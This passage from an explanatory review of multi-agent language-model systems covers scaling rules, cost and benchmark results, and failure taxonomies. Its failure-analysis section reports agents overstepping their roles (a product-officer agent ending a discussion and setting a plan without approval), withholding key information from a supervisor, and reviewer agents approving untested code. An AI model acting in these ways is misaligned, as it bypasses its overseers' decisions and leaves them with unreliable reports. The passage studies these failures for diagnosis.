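That second difference underlies the study's best-known rule, that extra agents are unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. As with the conformity threshold in debate, adding agents when a single agent is already strong can hurt performance more than it helps.

The figure comes from a regression, an equation that predicts each configuration's success rate from properties of the model, the task and the structure. The predictors are standardized, so each is a number of standard deviations above or below its average. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, set out the terms that matter here:

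*effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × single-agent success*

The first coefficient, 0.040, is the effect of more agents when single-agent success is average. The second, −0.236, is the change in that effect for each standard deviation that single-agent success rises. A larger team therefore helps when single-agent success is one standard deviation below average, where the effect is 0.040 + 0.236 = 0.276, and hurts when it is one standard deviation above, where the effect is −0.196. The effect is zero at 0.040/0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations above average, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%.

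In a later check on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the rule gave the right direction in 15 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark (94%). The exception was GPT-5 on software repair, where the best team solved 14 of 20 problems and the single agent solved 13.

This check is weaker than it looks. It used only 20 tasks per benchmark, so each score has a margin of error of about 20 points. It also compared the single agent with the best of four teams, and the highest of four noisy scores will often beat one noisy score even if the teams are no better. When the single agent is compared with the average of the four teams, the teams did better in six of the nine pairings where the single agent scored below 45%, and worse in all nine where it scored 45% or more. The evidence that teams stop helping when the single agent is strong is therefore better than the evidence that they help when it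 is weak.

Chance also links the two quantities in the rule, the single agent's score and the team's gain over it. Suppose a team and a single agent would both succeed on 45% of tasks in the long run. If the single agent happens to score 35%, the team will seem to help, and if it happens to score 55%, the team will seem to hurt. Yang and Shi prove that plotting gains against starting scores produces a downward-sloping line in this way even when ability has no effect on the gain.

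The 260 configurations also come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be alike. When Kim and colleagues correct for this, the −0.236 coefficient is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). They call the threshold their most robust finding because single-agent success by itself remains significant (p = 0.004). But that term has a positive coefficient (0.250), and the equation predicts success rates, not gains, so the term mainly shows that tasks easier for single agents are also easier for teams.

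Three newer models offer some support for the rule. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone, at the threshold, and its best teams scored 48%. Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% alone to 50% in its best team, and Gemini 3 Flash went from 34% to 48%.

If the rule holds, it applies to a model on a particular task, not to the model in general. The best GPT-5 team beat the single agent by 20 points on Terminal-Bench, where GPT-5 alone scored 30%, but by only five points on software repair, where it scored 65%. As models improve, single agents will score above the threshold on more of today's tasks, but they may still score below it on harder ones.

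### Do more tools make teams worse?

Kim and colleagues call the second regularity a tool-coordination trade-off. They argue that splitting a fixed budget among agents leaves each with too little to manage a large set of tools. Their main evidence in the paper's first version was a coefficient of −0.330 on the product of efficiency and the number of tools. Efficiency is the success rate divided by the ratio of a system's turns to a single agent's. It is 0.466 for a single agent, 0.120 for a centralized team and 0.074 for a hybrid team.

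This coefficient has the wrong sign. Its negative value means that more efficient systems lose more as tools are added, and the single agent is the most efficient system. In the preprint's own example with 16 tools, the penalty is 2.46 for the single agent and 0.39 for the hybrid team.

A second coefficient, −0.141, fits the argument better. It applies to overhead (the extra turns a team takes) multiplied by the number of tools. Centralized teams took 285% more turns than a single agent and hybrid teams took 515% more, so under this term their predicted performance falls further as tools are added.

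The scores show no clear relationship between the number of tools and how well teams do compared with a single agent. The decentralized team did slightly better than the single agent on WorkBench, which has 16 tools, while the largest losses were on PlanCraft, which has four. With so few benchmarks, the effect of the number of tools is also hard to separate from other differences between them. After the correction for similar results within benchmarks, the efficiency-and-tools term is not significant (p = 0.205), and Kim and colleagues now describe it as a directional pattern.

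### Do teams multiply errors?

In a January 2026 summary for Google, Kim and colleagues reported that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralized teams by 7.8, hybrid teams by 5.1 and centralized teams by 4.4. They attributed the gap between independent and centralized teams to the orchestrator, which can check each result before passing it on.

These figures come from an analysis of traces, which contain everything the agents wrote along the way, and do not mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often. Measured by whole tasks, the error ratio is only about 1.1 to 1.3. On the first four benchmarks, independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. The first version of the preprint defined amplification as a relative probability of failure, which could not have reached 17.2 at these rates, since even a team that failed every task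 would have a ratio of 1.87. The revision separates the trace-level measure from the task-level one.

A team can write many more errors than a single agent and still submit fewer, if another agent catches them. Teams with some form of checking had a factual error rate 22.7% lower than a single agent's on average, and 31.4% lower in finance. The rate for teams of independent agents was 4.6% higher than a single agent's.

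The regression provides only limited support for error amplification as a general law. In the first version, the coefficient on amplification multiplied by the number of tools was −0.097, which suggested that errors do more damage when agents have many tools. In the revision, it is 0.022 and not significant. The coefficient on amplification multiplied by single-agent success is −0.080 and remains significant after the correction for similar results (p = 0.030), which means that structures with more errors in their traces do relatively worse on tasks where a single agent does well.

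But Kim and colleagues used one amplification figure for each structure across all six benchmarks, so the equation can't be used to separate the effect of errors from that of other differences between structures, such as independent and centralized teams.

### How well does the equation predict?

The study's claims became more modest between the first version and the published one:

| | First version | Revised and published version |
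|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 180 | 260 |
| Benchmarks | 4 | 6 |
| Cross-validated R² | 0.513 | 0.373 |
| Single-agent success × number of agents | −0.408 | −0.236 |
| Error amplification × number of tools | −0.097, significant | 0.022, not significant |
| Predicting success on a new benchmark | R² of 0.89 | described as a challenge |
| Best structure chosen correctly | 87% | 87% |
| Status of the result | "first universal equation for agentic systems" | "a practical selection rule" |

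An R² of 0.373 means the equation explains about 37% of the variation in success among configurations that were not used to fit it. An equation with only four basic predictors reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little. Replacing the general index of model ability with each model's average single-agent score on these benchmarks raised the full equation's R² to 0.413.

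The equation identified the best of the five structures for 87% of the left-out configurations, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. In the Google summary, Kim and colleagues described this as 87% of "unseen tasks", but the left-out configurations came from benchmarks already in the data, so the equation could draw on how other models had done on the same tasks. This makes it useful to a developer who is changing models, but much less useful to one with a new kind of task.

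It also failed to pick the best structure for the three newer models. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it ranked the hybrid team first, with a predicted score of 56%. The hybrid teams actually scored between 39% and 44%, and in each case a centralized or decentralized team did better.

### A test with customers

In all six benchmarks, the agent works without a user. Many deployed agents instead talk to a customer, who may leave out important facts, change their mind or ask for something the company forbids. In October 2026, Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule in this setting, following a preregistered plan.

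They used τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which another model, here GPT-5.2, plays the customer. It covers an airline, a shop and a telecom company. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools and can change settings on their own device, which is called dual control. Success depends mainly on whether the database or device is in the right state when the conversation ends.

The single agent was the benchmark's standard one. The team was centralized and had three agents built from the same model:

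- An orchestrator planned the work and was the only one to talk to the customer.
- A database agent was the only one with tools.
- A policy advisor answered questions about the company's rules.

Each system attempted 50 tasks three times for each pairing of model and company, and the study included about 7,950 conversations. Yang and Shi limited only the tokens a team could write. In a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so a limit on the total would mostly have penalized teams for rereading the same instructions. The limit was four times what a single agent wrote in a fairly long conversation (the 75th percentile), which is far more generous than the equal thinking budgets in Tran and Kiela's study.

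The table shows success rates in percent, with the single agent first and the team second.

| Model | Airline | Shop | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 42.7 → 45.3 | 68.0 → 44.7 | 32.7 → 19.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 74.7 → 58.0 | 76.0 → 48.0 | 77.3 → 66.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.7 → 62.7 | 77.3 → 41.3 | 34.0 → 12.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7 → 55.3 | 80.0 → 25.3 | 91.3 → 10.7 |

The team did worse than the single agent in 11 of these 12 pairings and tied in one, GPT-5 nano on the airline tasks. On a weighted average, the team scored 28 points lower, with a 95% interval from 12 to 44. The small open model Qwen3.5-4B scored 23.3% on the telecom tasks as a team and 94.7% as a single agent. A larger Qwen model also did worse as a team, but its results failed the study's technical checks.

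The rule was right in 10 of 12 pairings, excluding the tie, whose single-agent score was too close to the 45% threshold to classify. All ten were above the threshold, where the rule predicts that a team will do worse. In the two pairings below it, both with the telecom company, the rule predicted a gain, but the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Always using a single agent would have been the right choice in all 12.

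Conversations in which the team ran out of tokens accounted for 74% of the average loss. Removing the token limit in the three pairings where the single agent scored below 45% helped only one of them much. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's telecom team matched the single agent's score but wrote 5.5 times as many tokens. GPT-5 nano's telecom team still scored 10 points below the single agent.

The team also failed at preventing forbidden changes to the database, the job that might have justified using it. It made such changes in 43 of 1,950 conversations and the single agent in 55, a difference that could easily be chance. The number of failures in which the system never made a required change rose from 126 with the single agent to 268 with the team.

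A serious design problem limits what these results show about teams in general. The orchestrator could not see the descriptions of the database agent's tools, so it often gave orders that the database agent couldn't carry out as written. Only 25% of its orders to change something went through exactly as issued, but the plan required 90%. Showing the orchestrator the descriptions raised the share to 72% (13 of 18 orders) in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment.

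In a control run, one agent planned and reviewed each step in a single context, under the same token limit as the team. On the telecom tasks with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, this agent scored 36%, compared with 34% for the ordinary single agent and 12% for the team. The extra planning therefore did not cause the team's low score. The cause was either dividing the work or the missing tool descriptions, which the control agent could see.

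The choice of simulated customer also affected the results. With the older GPT-4.1 in that role, GPT-5 nano scored 37.3% alone on the airline tasks, and its team scored 10 points higher. This was the study's only clear gain for a team, and the rule would predict a gain there. Yang and Shi could not determine whether teams lose more as models improve, because there were so few low scores and the differences between companies were so large.

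Having to converse with a customer may put a team at a disadvantage. The customer reveals information one message at a time, so the orchestrator can't divide the task in advance, and every step has to pass through the one agent that talks to the customer. In this respect, customer service is more like crafting than financial research.

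## What do subagents gain in deployed systems, and at what cost?

Unlike a customer's problem, a research request usually arrives complete, so an orchestrator can divide it before work starts. Anthropic built the Research feature of its assistant Claude on this principle. It described the design in June 2025, when the feature ran on models that are now several generations old.

### Anthropic's research system

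One of the company's test questions asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* sets out how the system handles such a request:

1. The lead agent (the orchestrator) works out an approach and saves its plan outside its context. The software cuts the context once it passes 200,000 tokens, and the plan might otherwise be lost.
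2. The lead starts several subagents and gives each one part of the question.
3. Each subagent searches the web, judges the results and searches again, all in its own context, and then returns its findings.
4. The lead combines the findings and decides whether anything is missing. If so, it starts more subagents.
5. Once the lead has enough, a separate citation agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

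Much of the trouble in Anthropic's system came from how the lead agent delegated work. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions, Anthropic reports (quoted in Willison, 2025). Short instructions also led subagents to duplicate work. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* (2025) repeats Anthropic's example of a lead that asked only for research on "the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others ran the same searches on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic therefore had the lead give every subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

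### What the 90.2% gain includes

On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. This gain is relative, and Anthropic gave no underlying scores, so its size in percentage points is unknown.

The comparison did not hold computing constant. Anthropic's agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. If the evaluation followed this pattern, the group used about 3.75 times as many tokens as the single agent, a ratio Epoch AI calculated from those two figures. The group also mixed two models, which probably hurt its performance, since Sonnet 4 was the smaller one.

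Anthropic thinks multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. It analysed scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in scores. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. These figures suggest that a single agent with the same number of tokens would have come closer to the multi-agent system's performance. But they come from a different test than the 90.2% gain, so they don't show that tokens produced four-fifths of it.

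Anthropic replies that a single agent could not have used so many tokens. Suppose five subagents each read 150,000 tokens of web pages and return a 2,000-token summary. The lead agent receives 10,000 tokens, while a single agent would have to read 750,000 with a context window of 200,000. This argument was good in June 2025 but is weaker now that agents can compress their history as they work. When budgets were matched more closely, Kim and colleagues' best team gained only about three percentage points over a single agent on a related web-research benchmark.

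A group can outperform a single model by answering more accurately, finishing sooner or finding more information. The board-member question mostly tests how much information a system can find, because it requires collecting hundreds of names. A group that does this well won't necessarily reason better about any one company.

### Cognition's objection

The day before Anthropic's article appeared, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, an essay by co-founder Walden Yan. *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes his two principles. The first is that agents should share their full traces, because individual messages leave too much out. The second is that every action carries unstated decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

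Yan illustrated the problem with the task of copying Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent builds the background and another draws the bird. Each has only the orchestrator's instructions, so the first may produce a background that looks like Mario and the second a bird from a different game.

Sharing the full trace helps only in part. In *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), the record of a later session, Yan points out that subagents working at the same time still can't see each other's current choices, so they may pick different coding styles or write the same function twice. He preferred to have agents work one after another, each with the full trace of what came before, which is close to having a single agent. But the trace eventually outgrows the context window. Cognition trained a separate model to compress it, and Yan warned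 that this takes a lot of work to do well.

The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. LangChain points out that Anthropic's subagents mostly read, which rarely causes conflicts, and that the lead agent writes the final report alone. Anthropic also said that most coding offered fewer parallel tasks than research. Yan accepted subagents that only look things up, as he said Claude Code's did at the time.

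Cognition has since moved some way towards multi-agent systems. In April 2026 Yan wrote that "a narrower class works", in which several agents contribute intelligence but only one writes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) summarizes three designs that the company uses:

- **A reviewer with an empty context.** One Devin writes the code and a second, which has seen none of the first one's work, reviews it. The reviewer catches an average of two bugs per proposed change, and about 58% of them are severe. The first agent then decides which reports to act on, because it knows what the user asked for.
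- **A "smart friend".** A small, fast model can ask a stronger one for help. This disappointed Cognition at first, because its own SWE-1.5 model was poor at recognising when it needed help and what to ask. Pairing two frontier models, Claude and GPT, worked better, since each could take the subtasks it was best at.
- **A manager.** One Devin splits up a large project, assigns the parts to others and combines the results.

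The review figures show that a second look finds real bugs, which supports the case for independent checking. They don't show how many bugs the first Devin would have found if it had used the same number of tokens to check its own code.

In the manager design, several agents edit in parallel, each working on an independent batch in its own virtual machine, and the coordinator resolves any conflicts. This separation matters because parallel editing seems to break the rule that only one agent writes. Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) suggests using the design for jobs such as replacing an icon library across a whole website. Cognition still considers free-form networks of negotiating agents mostly a distraction.

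### Fifty web apps

Building a web application is a harder test of this approach. The work divides naturally into a database, an interface and the code that connects them, but the parts have to fit together. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (October 2026) compared single agents with teams on 50 such applications from the company's own benchmark, Vibe Code Bench. Each system had to build a complete, working app from a product description. Browser agents then tested the app by clicking through it, and the score was the share of tests it passed.

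Vals AI tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each alone and as the lead of a team. Each was run at medium and maximum reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks. A lead could run up to five subagents at once, and those subagents could not start others. Both leads received the same short instruction to split the work into independent parts, delegate them, and then integrate and check the result. Each cell of the table lists the single agent's result first and the team's second.

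| Model and effort | Score | Difference in points (95% interval) | Mean cost per app | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | 77.6% → 84.9% | +7.3 (2.3 to 12.4) | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12.4 → 11.9 min |
| Sol, maximum | 89.0% → 90.4% | +1.4 (−1.7 to 4.5) | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38.4 → 27.6 min |
| Opus, medium | 91.5% → 91.2% | −0.3 (−3.2 to 2.5) | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20.3 → 26.6 min |
| Opus, maximum | 89.8% → 93.2% | +3.4 (−1.4 to 8.3) | $23.77 → $122 | 74.7 → 174.1 min |

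The teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as the single agents. Only Sol's gain at medium effort was statistically significant (p = 0.005), and it would remain so after correcting for four comparisons. The other results are less conclusive. For Opus at maximum effort, the interval includes both a small loss and a gain of eight points.

Sol's gain may not contradict Kim and colleagues' 45% rule, even though Sol alone scored 77.6%, because the two figures measure different things. The 45% refers to whole tasks completed, while Vals AI gave partial credit for every test an app passed. An app that passes three-quarters of its tests may still be unusable, so Sol's success rate on whole apps could have been much lower.

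More thinking raised Sol's score further than a team did. At maximum effort, the single agent scored 89.0%, 11.4 points more than at medium effort, but it cost $4.82, compared with $3.07 for the medium-effort team. A straight line between Sol's two single-agent results gives a rough estimate of 83.5% at $3.07, which is 1.4 points below the team's score. A single agent at that price might well beat the estimate, because extra thinking usually brings smaller and smaller gains. The team may therefore have had no advantage in accuracy for the same money.

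Sol's medium-effort team was faster, though, finishing in 12 minutes while the maximum-effort single agent took 38. Someone who wanted a better app than Sol could build alone at medium effort, but didn't want to wait half an hour, had a good reason to use the team.

Changing the model was another option. Opus alone at medium effort scored 91.5% for $4.08 in about 20 minutes, beating both Sol teams at less than half the cost of the maximum-effort one. Raising the effort did not measurably improve Opus's results, though it made the single agent almost six times as expensive. The Opus teams had little room to improve on this benchmark, so harder applications might give a different result.

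### Paying to read the same text again

According to Vals AI, most of the teams' extra cost came from cached input. The software sends the agent's whole context to the model again at every step, and the provider charges less for text it has already processed and stored in a cache. For Opus 5.5, a million tokens of new input cost $4, storing them in the cache costs $5, and reading them from the cache costs $0.20 each time (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*).

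Even at a twentieth of the normal price, the cost of rereading the context adds up. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and adds 1,000 tokens with every call. After 100 calls, its context is only about 120,000 tokens long, but the agent has read about 7 million tokens. That costs about $1.40 with the cache and would cost about $28 without it.

Splitting the work does not necessarily make this worse. If five subagents made 20 of those calls each, starting from the same instructions, they would read about 3 million tokens between them, because no single context would grow long. At maximum effort, however, the subagents in the Opus teams read a median of 224 million cached tokens per app and the lead agent read another 17 million, compared with 55 million for the single agent. The teams must therefore have made many more calls, or carried much longer contexts, than they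 would have needed if they had simply divided the single agent's work.

At $0.20 per million, these cache reads cost about $48 for a team and $11 for a single agent. The $37 gap is well short of the $98 difference in average cost. The two differences aren't directly comparable, because the first uses medians and the second uses averages, which a few very expensive runs can raise a lot. One team ran out of time while still checking its app, at an estimated cost of $189. Storing new text in the cache also costs 25 times as much as reading it back, so each subagent's fresh context probably added a good deal to the cost.

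Opus's teams were slow because of how they were organized. Their lead usually began by writing a shared contract that set out how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in waves, each of which had to wait for the one before. Sol's lead instead split the app among parallel subagents within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Opus's contract is a sensible answer to Yan's problem of conflicting decisions, but waiting for each wave loses much of the time that parallel work could save. At maximum effort, the Opus team took 2.3 times as long as a single Opus agent, while Sol's team took 28% less time than a single Sol agent.

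Anthropic reported a much larger saving for its research system, where parallel work cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. Willison quotes its description of the two changes responsible. The lead agent started three to five subagents at once instead of one after another, and each subagent used three or more tools at once. The 90% therefore compares the system with a slower version of the same multi-agent system. A single agent can also call several tools at once, so some of the saving doesn't require multiple agents.

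### Covering more ground

For some jobs, the main difficulty is leaving nothing out. A single agent that checks a program of 50,000 files for security flaws has to decide where to look and when it has looked enough. Cognition's *Agentic MapReduce* (2026) describes a system that works from a list of code to check instead. An agent studies the program and writes rules for recognising code that might matter, such as code that handles logins. Ordinary software applies the rules to every file and sorts the matches into batches. A separate subagent investigates each batch, another agent merges the findings, and further agents try to reproduce the serious ones.

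The system is thorough only if the rules are good, since no agent will read a file that matches none of them. Cognition accepts this because people can inspect and correct the rules. In its own test on dozens of published flaws, the system found 72% at $90.23 per run. Anthropic's security product found 68% at $131.87, and one from the coding company Cursor found 26% at $4.60. The four-point lead over Anthropic's product amounts to only a few flaws, and the scoring ignored findings outside the published set, so false alarms did not lower a scanner's score. Cognition also compared whole products and did not test one Devin working alone on the same task.

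In Cognition's system, the subagents never talk to each other. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), Anthropic tested whether communication helps. It gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and a shared forum where they could coordinate and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic pointed independent agents at particular sections of the code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21.

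The group found nearly 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents, but it used 27 million tokens and they used 6.5 million. Per million tokens, the group found about ten flaws and the independent agents about three. The independent agents also had to stay in each project's core directories, while the group could look anywhere, and roughly half of the group's findings came from outside the core. Counting only flaws in the core directories, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw.

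The group's clearest advantage was therefore breadth. Its agents chose where to search, built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. It is uncertain whether they needed the forum for this, because Anthropic did not give independent agents the same freedom and budget. The choice of model also made a large difference, since a coordinating group built on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws. The larger group still missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens.

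## How do multi-agent systems fail?

A final score shows that a team failed but not what went wrong, so researchers read the traces. Much of this work builds on the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) of Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*

### Fourteen failure modes

Cemri and colleagues drew their failure types from traces rather than from a list of expected failures. Six experts read 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, noted what went wrong and sorted their notes into types. Three annotators then did three rounds of labelling. In each round, they separately labelled a shared set of five traces, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions. They reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

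Reading every trace by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI's o1 model labelled the rest, using the definitions and some worked examples. When tested, it found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported were ones the experts had also marked. The latest version of the study covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, including ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2, a successor to AutoGen. The agents ran on GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama models, all now several generations old.

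| Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **System design** | | **44.2%** |
| Disobeying the task | The result breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| Disobeying the role | An agent does a job that belongs to another | 1.5% |
| Step repetition | Agents redo finished work | 15.7% |
| Lost history | An agent forgets recent exchanges and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| Missing the stopping point | Agents carry on because they don't recognise that they should stop | 12.4% |
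| **Misalignment between agents** | | **32.3%** |
| Conversation reset | A discussion restarts for no good reason and loses its progress | 2.2% |
| No request for clarification | An agent guesses when it should ask | 6.8% |
| Task derailment | The work drifts away from the goal | 7.4% |
| Withholding information | An agent knows something important and doesn't pass it on | 0.85% |
| Ignoring input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 1.9% |
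| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons its way to one action and takes another | 13.2% |
| **Verification and termination** | | **23.5%** |
| Premature termination | The agents stop before they have finished | 6.2% |
| Missing or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or only part of it gets checked | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | A check takes place but misses the error | 9.1% |

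The percentages are shares of all recorded failures, and one trace can contain several. Four modes account for more than half: repeated steps, actions that don't match the reasoning, missed stopping points and broken requirements. The small shares are rough because the o1 judge missed about a quarter of the failures that experts found. Withheld information is also hard to spot because the trace has to show that the agent had the information.

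*MASIF* (2026), a study of hidden errors in agent teams, kept 1,048 of the traces after dropping those with no verifiable outcome and those its researchers could not reproduce.

### Three failures, step by step

**Overstepping a role.** A ChatDev run begins with two agents, a chief executive and a chief product officer, discussing what to build. The product officer is supposed to advise and the chief executive to decide. In some traces, the product officer defined the product itself and ended the discussion without the chief executive's consent, and the programmer then worked from the unapproved plan.

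**Withholding information.** In AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps, a supervisor needed contact details that only a phone agent could look up:

1. The supervisor told the phone agent to log in with an email address as the username.
2. The phone agent read the app's documentation, which said that the username had to be a phone number.
3. It did not tell the supervisor, and tried the email address anyway. The login failed.
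4. The supervisor did not ask why. After several more attempts, it marked the task as failed.

The trace shows two failure modes. The phone agent did not share the needed information, and the supervisor did not ask for it. A single sentence from either would have solved the problem.

**Approving untested work.** Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a two-player chess game. Its reviewing and testing agents were instructed to check the work thoroughly, but they did little more than confirm that the code compiled and contained no "to do" comments. The finished game accepted illegal moves, a fault that a few test moves would have exposed.

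The same weakness appears outside programming. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later stages gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence.

### What the repairs gained

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two systems, first by rewriting the prompts and then by changing how the agents were organized. One system was AG2's MathChat, in which a student agent and an assistant that can run code solve school mathematics problems. The new prompt added a section on verification. The new structure had a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation.

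In ChatDev, the new prompts allowed only the senior agent to end a discussion, which directly addresses the product officer's overreach. The new structure replaced a fixed sequence of phases with a loop that ran until the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review comment, or the loop reached a limit. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| System and test | Original | New prompts | New structure |
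|---|---|---|---|
| MathChat with GPT-4 | 84.8 | 89.8 | 85.5 |
| MathChat with GPT-4o | 84.3 | 89.0 | 88.8 |
| ChatDev, HumanEval | 89.6 | 90.3 | 91.5 |
| ChatDev, ProgramDev | 25.0 | 34.4 | 40.6 |

The largest gain is on ProgramDev, a set of 32 small programs such as games, where ChatDev's scores of 25.0%, 34.4% and 40.6% correspond to 8, 11 and 13 programs. A difference of five programs could be chance. The loop also lets ChatDev do more work on each program, so some of the gain may come from extra computing. With GPT-4, MathChat improved by five points when its prompt told it to verify, and by less than one point when it got a dedicated verifier. A single agent can also follow an instruction to verify, so the five-point gain is weak evidence about how organization affects performance.

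### When discussion fails to correct mistakes

MAST covers whole systems, from task instructions to final checks. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) presents a taxonomy for debates alone. The team ran 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, coding, ethics and other subjects, using open models ranging from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-OSS-120B. They built the taxonomy from 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer.

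The taxonomy has six categories of failure: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. Language models did most of the sorting into these categories. When people described the failures in 200 of the debates without seeing the taxonomy, 93.4% of the errors they named fitted one of its detailed labels.

The study compared the failed debates with 500 that ended correctly, 91.2% of which also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of each group, and errors with tools or evidence were about equally common in both. But failures to recover from errors, such as ignoring a correction, appeared in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones. Premature consensus appeared in 71% of failures and 20% of successes.

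Part of this contrast follows from how failure is defined, because a group that corrects its mistake will usually reach the right answer and so won't count as a failure. The equal rates of reasoning errors are more informative because they suggest that the failed groups did not simply reason worse. However, the labels don't measure how serious each error was.

Letting agents retrieve documents reduced failures much more than enlarging the team or assigning roles. Retrieval cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-hop questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing a team from three agents to seven had no significant effect on failures overall, and assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect.

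Pitre and colleagues also tested whether software could predict an error one round before it began. The software used only how much the agents disagreed, how often they changed their answers and how confident they claimed to be, without reading their messages. The results below come from 304 debates, half of which ended with the correct answer.

| Error predicted | Errors caught in advance | Warnings that were right |
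|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 69% | 60% |
| No recovery after a disagreement | 70% | 52% |
| No recovery after an "unknown" answer | 74% | 88% |

The third warning looks useful. The second is right only slightly more often than it is wrong, and its overall accuracy was 58%, compared with 55% for never warning. A warning predicts a particular error, which doesn't always lead to a wrong final answer; a fifth of the successful debates contained premature consensus. Pitre and colleagues suggest responses, such as checking the evidence before the agents agree, but they did not test whether acting on the warnings would prevent a debate from failing.

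### Which agent erred, and when?

After a run fails, a developer has to find out what to fix. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) named this task failure attribution. It means finding the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and the agent that made it.

In the earlier restaurant bill example, the manager didn't mention that the tip is calculated before tax, the programmer got the sum wrong, and the tester passed the program. Correcting the programmer's step would have fixed the program, but the manager's omission came first, so it is the decisive error.

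The study's dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs, 126 from automatically designed teams and 58 from a hand-built system with much longer traces. The researchers had models look for the error by reading the whole trace at once, reading it step by step, or repeatedly choosing which half contained it. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent at fault and 14.2% for naming the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), summarizing these results in *DCFA*, put step accuracy at about 15% for traces of ten steps and close to zero for traces approaching 100. They add that models tend to blame minor slips, such as an incomplete search, that a later step could have corrected.

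Stronger models have greatly improved these figures. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026), Bakish, Dudai and colleagues gave Anthropic's Opus 5 the raw traces of the automatically designed teams. It named the right step in 46.4% of the traces and the right agent in 67.2%. The researchers' own method maps which steps reused the output of earlier ones, then has an agent follow the error backwards through the map. This raised the scores to 55.2% and 71.2%, and 84% of the method's answers were within three steps of the right one.

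The map added 11 correct answers in 125 runs, a smaller improvement than newer models brought. A simpler change, grouping consecutive steps by the same agent, had a larger effect on an older model, raising Sonnet 4's step accuracy from 20.6% to 48.4%. But on the hand-built system, the best published methods still find the right step in only 17 of 58 runs (about 29%).

High scores elsewhere may overstate how well a method finds the step that caused a failure. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied single agents that handle airline and shop customers. On their data, a rule that always blames the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, because most of these agents failed by giving up. Such a run has no decisive step, so by convention the dataset marks the point where the agent gave up, which is at or near the end.

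Naagarajan and Streif replayed each run to find true decisive errors, meaning actions after which the goal was no longer reachable. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had one, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how far a method beats such a rule. Several published systems clearly beat such rules on other datasets.

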